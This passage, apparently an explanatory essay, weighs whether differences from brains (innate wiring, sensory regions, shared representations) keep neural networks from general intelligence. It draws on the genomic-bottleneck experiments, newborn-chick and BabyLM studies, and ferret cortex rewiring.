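# Are neural networks too unlike brains to reach general intelligence? Evolved structure, sensory regions and shared representations

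## The argument that brains show neural networks to be the wrong route

An artificial neural network, or network for short, is a program made of simple connected units, with the strength of each connection set by training on data. Almost all current artificial intelligence uses networks, from image recognition to the language models that write text and software. The name comes from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell, or neuron, as a device that is either on or off, and showed that connected devices of this kind could calculate. Real nervous systems do not work that way, and the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the scheme "complete rubbish" in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025).

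Some critics argue that neural networks are the wrong route to general intelligence because they differ from the human brain, its only undisputed example. General intelligence here means the ability to handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can, including unfamiliar ones. The critics point mainly to three differences: evolution wires brains in advance, brains have specialised regions for each sense, and members of a species share features that let them understand one another. Whether networks resemble brains and whether they need to are separate questions, but the argument treats them as one.

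### How a network learns

Suppose a network has to tell lemons from limes using two measurements of each fruit, yellowness and size, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two numbers go to two middle units, and each middle unit passes a number on to a single output unit. An output near 1 means lemon and an output near 0 means lime. This layout of units, layers and permitted connections is the network's architecture, and the programmer fixes it before training. There are six connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how much the connection counts. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. (In practice it then applies a further rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative total with zero.)

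The weights begin as random numbers. Suppose the first middle unit starts with weights of 0.5 for yellowness and 0.5 for size, the second with 1.0 and −0.5, and the output unit with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 for the two middle units. A lemon with yellowness 0.8 and size 0.6 then produces 0.7 in the first middle unit and 0.5 in the second, and the output is 0.38. The right answer is 1, so the output is too low by 0.62.

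Training now changes the weights, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and moves the weights with more influence on the result further. With a moderate step size, the weight of 0.4 rises to about 0.62 and the weight of 0.2 to about 0.36. The four earlier weights also shift, after a procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each contributed to the error. The network now outputs 0.71 for the same lemon. After many rounds with many fruits, it can usually sort fruit that was not in the training data. Large networks have far more layers and units but go through the same cycle. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) explains this process before arguing that such systems are a poor basis for general intelligence.

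The two numbers in the middle units, 0.7 and 0.5, are the untrained network's representation of the lemon. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input, and in a network it is a list of numbers. A lime with yellowness 0.2 and size 0.4 would be represented as 0.3 and 0. No one chooses these numbers, which follow from the weights. A second network with the same architecture but different starting weights might sort the fruit equally well and encode each one as a quite different pair of numbers.

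Learning by adjusting connections came from the study of brains. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that neural pathways strengthen with use, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, the first network that learned, put a version of this idea into a machine. But backpropagation, which made networks with many layers practical, had no direct basis in neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine. So the field had already stopped following neuroscience at one important point, and its results improved.

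### Three claims with one form

The critics' claims all have the same form: brains have some feature X, networks lack X, and general intelligence needs X, so networks will not reach general intelligence. The table sets out each claim in this form.

| Claim | Brains have X | Networks lack X | General intelligence needs X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance wiring | Evolution lays down much of the brain's circuitry before experience | A network starts from random weights | No system can learn all it needs from experience alone |
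| Sensory regions | Separate regions handle sight, hearing and touch | One general procedure trains a network on whatever numbers come in | A general mind requires dedicated machinery for each sense |
| Shared features | People have a common brain design and so understand one another | Each network forms its own representations | Minds must share features to pass on what they know |

People have made versions of all three claims. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring that the genome encodes. Sublime makes a related objection about the senses, that a network's input layer is fixed and a new kind of input requires retraining from scratch. The claim about shared features has a source in evolutionary psychology. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* (1997), Cosmides and Tooby argue that evolved circuits give all people common "frames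 of meaning" for interpreting each other's actions and intentions.

Neuroscience can show that brains have a feature, but not that neural networks must lack it, because the feature may emerge in training or a designer may add it. The premise that general intelligence needs the feature is even harder to support. The human brain is a single case, and it may have the feature because thinking requires it or only because a brain that grows from genes and runs on little energy had to develop that way. Brain anatomy alone therefore can't prove the premise, and one generally intelligent system without the feature would refute it.

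The feature also has to be the same in every premise. "Wired in advance" can mean detailed circuits for particular problems or just a rough layout. Networks have a rough layout in advance because their architecture is set before training. That architecture gives them an inductive bias, which is a tendency, built into a learner's design, to favour some solutions before it has seen data. Showing that brains have a rough layout therefore doesn't distinguish them from networks. A critic must show that brains have detailed circuits wired in advance and that intelligence depends on them.

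*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an argument for the shared-features claim's premise about people. If a complex trait needed six genes, each present in a tenth of the population, only one person in a million would have all six. The working trait would almost never appear, so natural selection could not favour its parts. Complex traits must therefore build up gene by gene, with each gene close to universal before others that depend on it can spread. On this reasoning, Einstein and a village idiot have very nearly the same brain design. Commenters on the essay objected that a dependent gene can spread when its partner is present in only 20% of the population, so long as it does no harm on its own, and that selection sometimes preserves variants because they are rare. These are good objections to calling complex traits universal, but they don't refute the weaker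 view that such traits are very widespread, which is all the shared-features claim requires.

The argument does not establish the same claim for machines. It explains how people came to share a design, but minds might also come to share features in some other way, such as by learning about the same world. Yudkowsky has separately doubted that artificial minds could easily exchange concepts they formed independently, but that claim needs its own evidence.

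Critics name many other differences. Neurons communicate in electrical pulses, or spikes, whose rate and pattern carry information. Quanta Magazine describes a neuron in a maggot, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires more the further the body stretches. Chemicals called neuromodulators retune circuits over seconds to minutes. The blog post *Why Brains Beat AI* adds that brains keep rewiring themselves while a network's architecture stays fixed, and that humans evolved to learn from each other. A short version of the post on a discussion forum ends by stating that these features "may be necessary" for general intelligence. To show that a difference is a limit, someone would have to identify a task that a system without the feature cannot do, or cannot do with reasonable resources. Sometimes a network can make up for the difference. It needs five to eight layers to match the complexity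 of one biological neuron, which requires more units and computing power but is no obvious barrier. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

### Evolved modularity

Disagreement about advance wiring and sensory regions goes back to an older dispute over how much of the mind is built in. One side describes the mind in terms of modules. In the broad sense, a module is a part of a brain or network that does one kind of task and can be damaged separately. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) started the modern debate, used the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module, among them speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter, a fixed place in the brain and a characteristic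 schedule of development. A system counts as a module if it has most of them to a fair degree.

Fodor considered encapsulation the most important feature of a module. An encapsulated module cannot use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind while it works. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and knows they are equal.

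Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that thought was not. A person deciding what to believe can draw on anything they know, which an encapsulated system by definition cannot do. Limiting modularity in this way makes it harder to use as an argument against neural networks. If Fodor was right, brains have specialised systems for the senses, but reasoning and planning, which are closest to what people mean by general intelligence, happen elsewhere and work differently. Fodor thought these open-ended processes were poorly suited to any kind of computational modelling known at the time, so his pessimism about machines would have rested on the parts of the mind that are not modules.

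The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the idea of modules to the whole mind. Their view, called evolved modularity, is that the mind consists largely of innate modules, each shaped by evolution to solve one problem. Innate here means specified by the genome before experience, rather than learned. Cosmides and Tooby compare the brain to a collection of dedicated minicomputers, with further circuits to combine their results. Circuits for hearing, they write, extract information from changes in air pressure and take no part in vision. They argue from engineering that one machine rarely solves two different problems well, which is why the body has both a heart and a liver. Similarly, a woman who used the same circuits to choose a mate as she uses to choose food might choose a mate badly.

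On this account, modules come with "crib sheets", built-in assumptions about their subject. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns more than towards scrambled ones, and at two and a half months infants react with surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another. Cosmides and Tooby argue that without such assumptions a child could learn very little, because too many hypotheses would fit whatever it saw. They follow the psychologist William James in holding that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. This directly supports the premise that general intelligence needs advance wiring. The argument also applies to machines, since they list the "connectionist net", an older term for a neural network, among the successive images of the mind as a blank slate.

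Cosmides and Tooby's best-known experiments concern reasoning. They gave people four cards and a rule such as "If a person goes into Boston, then that person takes the subway", and asked which cards they would have to turn over to catch a violation. Fewer than 25% of people typically get such problems right. Far more did so when the rule described a bargain and breaking it meant cheating, as in having to make the bed before eating the cookies. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have circuits specialised for detecting cheats.

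The striking jump in performance is evidence of a difference between tasks, which several kinds of mind could produce. If cheat detection had a separate module, brain damage should sometimes destroy that module and spare everything near it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that deficits in reasoning about social exchange occur together with other social impairments. It also raises an objection to the engineering argument: a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as a large set of specialised devices. The programs in such a library could be learned. The encyclopedia concludes that compelling general arguments for modules throughout the mind are "hard to come by".

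Later evolutionary psychologists loosened the definition of a module. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation alone and drop Fodor's requirements of encapsulation and automatic operation. This definition gives critics of neural networks a weaker argument, because a trained network may well contain functionally specialised parts.

### The universal learning hypothesis

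The rival view starts from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles sight, hearing, movement, language and planning. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that it has much the same structure throughout. If its areas look alike but do such different jobs, perhaps they all run one learning procedure and differ in the input they receive. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, named this family of ideas the universal learning hypothesis. It holds that the genome supplies mainly a general learning system and a rough layout, and experience supplies the rest. Cannell allows for an innate reward system and a small library of innate simple circuits, but holds that everything else significant in the mind, including how to recognise a face or follow a sentence, is learned.

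Cannell counted the success of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) as indirect support, and called general learning with a simple architecture a path to general intelligence, "perhaps the only viable path". The two conclusions are not equally well supported. A network that learns to recognise objects shows that general learning can do the job, but not that the brain does it that way. The network would recognise objects just as well if the brain turned out to be full of innate modules.

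Byrnes (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful only through learning, like a network with random weights. This part consists of the cortex and striatum (about 80% of the volume) and the cerebellum (about 10%). The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and do not learn in this way. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

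Byrnes insists that learning from scratch is different from a blank slate. The genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns. The hypothesis allows for 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 parts of the cortex, although Byrnes thinks the cortex is much more uniform than that. This brings his position closer to that of Cosmides and Tooby, who point out that something unlearned must do the learning. The remaining dispute is over how much information about faces, objects or other minds is innate.

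Some of that content could be in the goals of learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an intermediate position in which evolution built many specific cost functions that train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is the measure of error that training lowers; in the lemon example, it was based on the gap between the output and 1. An animal with the right cost functions would reliably learn what its way of life requires, without being born with a circuit for it. Neural networks also have cost functions, chosen by people, so if this position is correct, the innate part of the brain has a closer counterpart in machine learning than the critics think.

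Evolved modularity predicts that a region built for hearing will do other tasks poorly, and that complex abilities will appear on schedule in children whose experience differs widely. The universal learning hypothesis predicts that a region of cortex will learn whatever task its inputs make possible, including tasks with no evolutionary history, and that any skilled behaviour in a newborn will come from the brainstem and nearby structures. These predictions are difficult to test in young infants. Byrnes notes that researchers still disagree on whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music produce the same response, and that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

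They differ over machines as well. Cosmides and Tooby expected a general learner without built-in knowledge to be weak because it would get lost among endless possibilities. AlphaGo Zero, a network-based program from the company DeepMind, is evidence against the strong form of that prediction. It learned the board game Go by playing itself, without studying human games. According to Sublime, after 40 days and about 200 million games, neither people nor earlier programs could match it. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which everyday life does not, and no person could play even a thousandth of those games. Built-in knowledge may therefore still greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. A critic who makes only this weaker claim is no longer arguing that general intelligence is impossible without built-in knowledge, only that reaching it would take much more experience.

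### Innate modules and learned modules

Much of the evidence in this dispute is evidence that the brain has modules. Researchers find a patch of brain that responds to one kind of thing, or an injury that removes one ability. Such a finding does not show that the genome specified the module, because learning can also produce specialised parts.

Reading is the clearest case of a learned ability that can be damaged separately from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists impaired reading and writing among the selective losses that follow local brain damage. Writing is a recent cultural invention, as Cosmides and Tooby themselves say, and the mechanisms behind it did not evolve for that purpose. So an ability can be modular in this sense even if it took years of schooling to acquire. Reading may use older innate circuits, as a defender of evolved modularity can reply, but the specialisation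 for reading still came from experience.

The fact that a module sits in the same place in everyone also does not settle whether it evolved or was learned. Cannell concedes that this regularity, which anatomists have known about for a century, seemed to favour evolved modularity strongly. But the universal learning hypothesis can also explain it. The genome lays out the main pathways from the eyes and ears, so the same kind of signal reaches the same patch of cortex in each brain, and a common learning procedure then produces a common map. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but does not specify how to sing one, so the bird learns by trial and error. Every member of the species ends up with the same skill, even though the circuits that produce it are learned.

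Even Fodor's favourite example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, appears to be influenced by experience. Its strength varies with culture, and it barely affects adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari. Vision can be encapsulated while it operates even if childhood surroundings shaped how it works.

Conversely, an ability that appears late may still be innate and simply slow to mature. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of teeth, which babies lack at birth but do not learn to grow. To find out where a module came from, researchers have to vary the experience and see whether the module changes, or ask how much wiring the genome could specify.

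## How much brain wiring the genome can carry

Evolved brain structure passes to the next generation mainly through the genome, so the genome's capacity limits how much wiring can be innate. Zador (2019) based an argument about both brains and machines on that limit in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*.

### Competence soon after birth

The argument starts from how little time young animals have to learn. Squirrels leap between trees when they are only months old, colts walk a few hours after birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Image-recognition networks at the time learned mostly from pictures that people had labelled with the right answer. One system that answered questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question every second, day and night, would take nearly four months to collect that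 many answers.

Many researchers concluded that children must have a much better learning procedure that works on unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that such a procedure may exist but doubts that it could explain the colt. The alternative is that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

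Natural selection should favour abilities that are present at birth. If one species is born with 98% of its adult ability, and an otherwise equal rival is born with 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is useful when conditions change faster than genes can evolve. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Zador therefore describes innate wiring as a scaffold for learning. Rat pups form a map of space in the brain the first time they explore outside the nest, so they must be born with the tendency to make such maps, even though each map depends on the place.

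Zador concludes that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities and "is not general at all". He argues that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's can match it. He compares machines to planes, which fly faster and carry more than birds but can't dive into the water to catch a fish.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence about animals, since a different kind of wiring might produce the same abilities. Later developments also count against part of the argument. In 2019 Zador wrote that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. He suggested aiming first for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be a small step. Language models have since learned to write fluent text and working software without first acquiring a mouse's abilities.

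### The wiring calculation

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. A full wiring list would have to name the target of every one. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The whole list therefore needs

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four chemical bases and so carries 2 bits, which gives 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. The list of the brain's connections is some 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than these figures give. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-authored, puts it at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex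 alone.

Different assumptions change the figure but not the conclusion. The shortfall grows if the list also records the strength of each connection, or if part of the genome is needed to build the rest of the body. It shrinks if neurons connect only to their neighbours. With a choice of 10,000 nearby targets, each connection would need only about 13 bits, but the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long. A genome does have room for the wiring of a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

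The human genome must therefore carry compact rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. In real brains, molecules on the surfaces of neurons act as tags that help growing fibres find their targets. The cortex also seems to repeat similar small circuits many times. Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the limit on how much wiring information the genome can pass from one generation to the next.

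Both sides of the dispute over innateness claim this result. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), a theoretical paper, calls hereditary information "fundamentally insufficient to pre-wire a fully specified nervous system". If the genome can't supply the detail, something else must, and experience is the obvious candidate. That suits the universal learning hypothesis. Zador draws nearly the opposite lesson. Evolution had to find short rules that produce useful circuits, and the lack of space may have improved them by leaving no room for accidental detail. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, which Zador takes as a hint that the human limit is an advantage. (Genome size is a poor measure of information, though, because very large genomes contain a great deal of repeated DNA.)

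The calculation can't settle this, because it limits only how much information the genome can carry, not what that information is about. Six billion bits are far too few to list every connection, but evolved modularity doesn't require such a list. They might be plenty for rules about snakes, faces or grammar, if such rules can be short. Some of the missing detail may come from repeated use of the same rules, and some from chance in how the brain grows, rather than from experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as holding both innate expectations and the mechanisms for learning. The calculation leaves open whether a short set of rules can specify a circuit for a particular, difficult job.

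### Generating a large network from a small one

Simple wiring rules can produce repeated patterns, but it is hard to see how they could produce a spider's ability to build a web. Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether such rules could produce complex abilities. A large network performs a task, and a small one stands in for the genome. Each unit in the large network has a label made of binary digits, and each digit represents whether a molecular tag is present or absent. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair fills in all the weights of the large network.

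The researchers trained the two networks in turns:

1. They trained the large network on its task for a short time.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the weights that resulted.
3. They set the large network's weights to the small network's approximations, and began again.

After 500 rounds they generated a large network from the small one and tested it without further training. The first task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the second was to sort colour photographs into ten categories such as aeroplanes, cars and cats. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either task.

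| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, performance on the digits fell to chance, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight. A network for the video game BeamRider kept almost all of its skill at 492-fold compression and still played very well at about 3,500-fold.

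So a short description can specify a circuit for a particular job, which helps the case for innate modules. At 32 bits per number, the digit recogniser needs about 63,000 bits, and a store the size of the human genome could hold about 95,000 of them. But fitting the brain's wiring into the genome would require about 600,000-fold compression, and the best results here are in the thousands. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the small network need only grow with the logarithm of the number of units in the large one, so bigger networks should allow more compression, but they did not test anything near the size of a brain. Trained networks are also easy to compress to begin with, since 90% of their weights can be deleted with little loss.

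The method of inheritance isn't realistic either, as the researchers acknowledge. Each generation passes on what its parent learned, as in Lamarck's theory of evolution rather than Darwin's. They suggest that natural selection can reach a similar result by favouring individuals that learn a useful skill quickly, until the skill is inborn. The experiment shows that good short descriptions exist, but not that blind variation and selection could produce them.

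On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead of ordinary ones but then improved at the same rate. This was surprising because Zador had argued in 2019 that inherited structure lets animals learn very rapidly.

Compression helped more with new tasks, though not always. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The photograph network did much better when trained on house numbers. Copying all its trained weights cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was carried over, the compressed version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Carrying over the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights.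 Early layers pick up general features of images, while late layers are tied to the original categories.

In another test, networks controlled a simulated two-legged cheetah that had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble along or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks compressed about fivefold made it run normally, and they adapted much sooner than ordinary networks when the researchers raised gravity by half. This fits Zador's idea that a narrow channel filters out accidental solutions. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to networks with feedback loops and separate modules. On both of its tasks, the generated networks held up better than directly trained ones as the tasks grew more complex.

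### Newborn chicks and networks with the same experience

Even if a genome could carry a skill, a newborn may still have learned it. Chicks are useful for testing this because they can walk on their first day and need no parent, so researchers can control everything they see. In a 2013 study by the psychologist Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object in view was a virtual shape rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to such an object and stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and recorded where each chick spent its time.

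Wood tested the chicks on 12 ranges of view, 11 of which they had never seen. Some of the new views changed the image more than swapping one object for the other. The chicks chose correctly 79% of the time for the familiar view and 69% for the new ones, with chance at 50%. Wood concluded that the newborn brain has built-in machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, then trained networks on views like those the chicks had seen. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around in it, and used 10,000 of the resulting images for each of the chamber's four versions. The networks received no labels at this stage. Some learned, for instance, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. Networks trained with the best methods recognised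 the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did.

These were convolutional networks, in which each unit receives a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. This layout already suits a world where an object can appear anywhere, so it might account for much of their accuracy. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, measured its contribution by testing networks before and after training. Built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other. Without training, a 34-layer network scored 76.1% and a 10-layer network scored 60.1%. Training raised the larger network's score by only 4.2 points but raised the smaller one's to 88.9%. A four-layer network that learned by matching images close together in time improved from 52.5%, nearly chance, to 77.2%.

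Transformers, which learn which parts of an input to relate to one another, have much less spatial structure built in. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that two kinds of transformer also matched the chicks. A convolutional network beat the transformers by 7.3% and 19.6%, so the extra structure helped but was not essential. Because general learning was enough, Wood and his co-authors withdrew the earlier conclusion. They now argue instead that the newborn brain has a general system for learning from sequences of images.

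The percentages are not strictly comparable. To score a network, the researchers trained a final layer on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. The networks still scored well above chance with labels from just one range. Without labels, most networks could tell the familiar object from the new one, but that test measured differences in error, so it gave no percentage to compare with the chicks' 69%.

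The amount of experience is also uncertain. If a chick's visual system takes in a new image every tenth of a second and the chick sleeps half the time, it receives about 430,000 images in its first day and three million in its first week. The largest training set had 80,000 images, fewer than the chick receives in a day, but the networks typically went through their images 100 times. Counting repeats, that is eight million images, more than the chick receives in the week.

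Networks did worse when they had to control a body and gather their own images. Pak and Lee (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, report that these embodied networks became attached to an object much as chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals*, every real chick recognised its object against new backgrounds, but no artificial chick did. The artificial chicks still lack something in how real chicks learn or in what they have at birth. Samantha Wood (2026), from the same research group, argues that general networks need bodies adapted to particular tasks, which would mean that part of the innate contribution lies outside the brain.

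Chicks also have some innate visual content. According to the review *Face processing in animal models*, young chicks that have never seen a face have neurons that respond more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted one. But the genome need not specify every structure present at hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before birth, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that these could train a general network into something like a convolutional one. If so, some wiring that looks innate would be learned in the egg.

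### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

Most large networks now learn in two stages. Developers first pretrain a base model on a huge and varied body of data, then make further versions of it with much less training. One reply to Zador is that pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood. On this view, a network with random weights is like an animal lineage before evolution has shaped it, so comparing the network's whole training with one child's experience is unfair.

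Zador largely agrees with this comparison. An animal is the product of two nested processes, evolution over generations and learning within a lifetime, whereas a network's training has to take the place of both. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for this training as "supervised learning". A newborn's quick start also depends on an enormous amount of data, because evolution acted on quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

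The comparison holds for the effect of pretraining, which prepares a learner for new tasks. The network pretrained on photographs learned house numbers in one pass instead of 20. Critics who say that networks start from nothing are describing them before pretraining, and people rarely use them in that state, so the advance-wiring argument fails in this respect.

But a base model passes on all its weights, while an animal passes on only its genome. A network with one billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits, nearly three times the capacity of the human genome, and many language models are far larger. Pretraining can therefore pass on particular facts that would never fit through the genomic bottleneck. Gradient descent also gives more detailed feedback, calculating a correction for every weight, whereas natural selection acts only through how many offspring an animal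 leaves. Evolution may have needed vastly more data simply because each life provided so little information.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution is weakest for language. Evolution may have given children a brain that learns languages easily, but it can't have given them English vocabulary or the date of a battle. Children learn these in childhood and language models in pretraining. Much of pretraining therefore corresponds to childhood, and it makes sense to compare how much language children and models need.

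### How much language children and networks need

*BabyBabelLM* (2025), which presents a collection of training texts in 45 languages, estimates that English learners hear fewer than 100 million words by maturity, while current language models train on more than 10 trillion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives figures of about 100 million words for a 13-year-old and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for Meta's model Llama 3. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give a ratio of 150,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

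Developers choose to use that much text, so the ratio doesn't show how much a network needs. A better guide is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another. The usual test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

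*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best results from the competition and related studies. The top score was 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for models trained on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the majority answer of a group of adults is right 96% of the time. Children process grammar much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. So the best small models come fairly close to people on this test after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard.

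The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar, which are rare in speech to children. One model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions and was barely above chance at forming questions, which did not improve with 50 million words. The models also have an advantage that is not reflected in the word counts. They usually go through their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once, so ten passes through 100 million words give a model a billion words of exposure.

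On the other hand, a child gets much more than words. Adults point at things, look at them and respond to what the child says, and a model trained only on text gets none of this. Some of the gap may come from missing experience rather than missing innate knowledge. But Bazin and colleagues found that replacing speech to children with Wikipedia articles made no consistent difference to the models' scores, whereas a toddler would presumably do much worse with such a change. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, and that the small models neither prove nor disprove the need for innate grammar.

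The larger models learn grammar without built-in rules of language, but from far more text than any child hears. If children need such rules, they need them to learn grammar from only 50 million words.

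## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the hearing pathway

Researchers can rewire a newborn animal's brain to find out which parts of it are innate, which they can't do with a child's. If signals from the eye reach the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, evolved modularity predicts that the region will make poor use of them, while the universal learning hypothesis predicts that it will come to work much like a visual region. The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and colleagues began testing this in ferrets in the 1980s.

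### The surgery

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Some fibres from the retina, at the back of the eye, run to the visual part of the thalamus, which passes signals on to the primary visual cortex. Others run to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Signals from the ear go through a separate part of the thalamus to the primary auditory cortex.

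One day after the ferrets were born, surgeons destroyed the superior colliculus and cut off the auditory thalamus from its normal input. Retinal fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus without being surgically attached. The surgeons left the thalamus's connections to the cortex intact, so signals from the eye reached the auditory cortex by the route that signals from the ear would normally take.

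The method came from work on hamsters, according to the review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*. Damaging a newborn hamster's superior colliculus sends retinal fibres to places that normally get little or no visual input. If the incoming fibres for hearing or touch are also cut, retinal fibres can grow into the thalamic relay for that sense. The operation has to happen very early. In a newborn ferret, fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex proper, and the long connections within the cortex have not begun to form, so the rewired ferrets' auditory cortex went through most of its development while receiving visual signals.

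### Visual maps in auditory cortex

Neurons in normal auditory cortex lie in order of the pitch they respond to, from low to high along one dimension. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) reported a two-dimensional map of the visual scene in the same area of rewired ferrets.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for a finer feature of the visual cortex in rewired ferrets. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges or stripes at one angle. Neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same angle, forming patches, and the patches for different angles meet at points called pinwheels, like slices of a pie. The researchers showed striped patterns to four rewired and three normal adult ferrets and photographed the surface of the brain, which reflects light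 slightly differently where neurons are active. They also recorded from single neurons.

The 42 neurons recorded in rewired auditory cortex were as selective for angle as the 48 recorded in normal visual cortex, and both groups fired about 14 times a second on average. Another 31 neurons in a neighbouring auditory area gave similar results. In two normal ferrets, the same kind of pattern produced no detectable response in auditory cortex.

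The map in rewired cortex was less orderly than the one in visual cortex. It had patches and pinwheels, but the patches were larger and less evenly spaced, and there were only a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre. Sur told MIT News that the rewired area had "less graceful organization".

The wiring within the cortex also changed. Neurons connect sideways to others several millimetres away, and researchers can inject a tracer at one spot to see which cells send fibres there. In normal auditory cortex, these cells form a band along the line of neurons tuned to the same pitch. In rewired cortex, they formed separate patches that spread in the other direction, as in visual cortex. The connections mostly joined patches that preferred similar angles.

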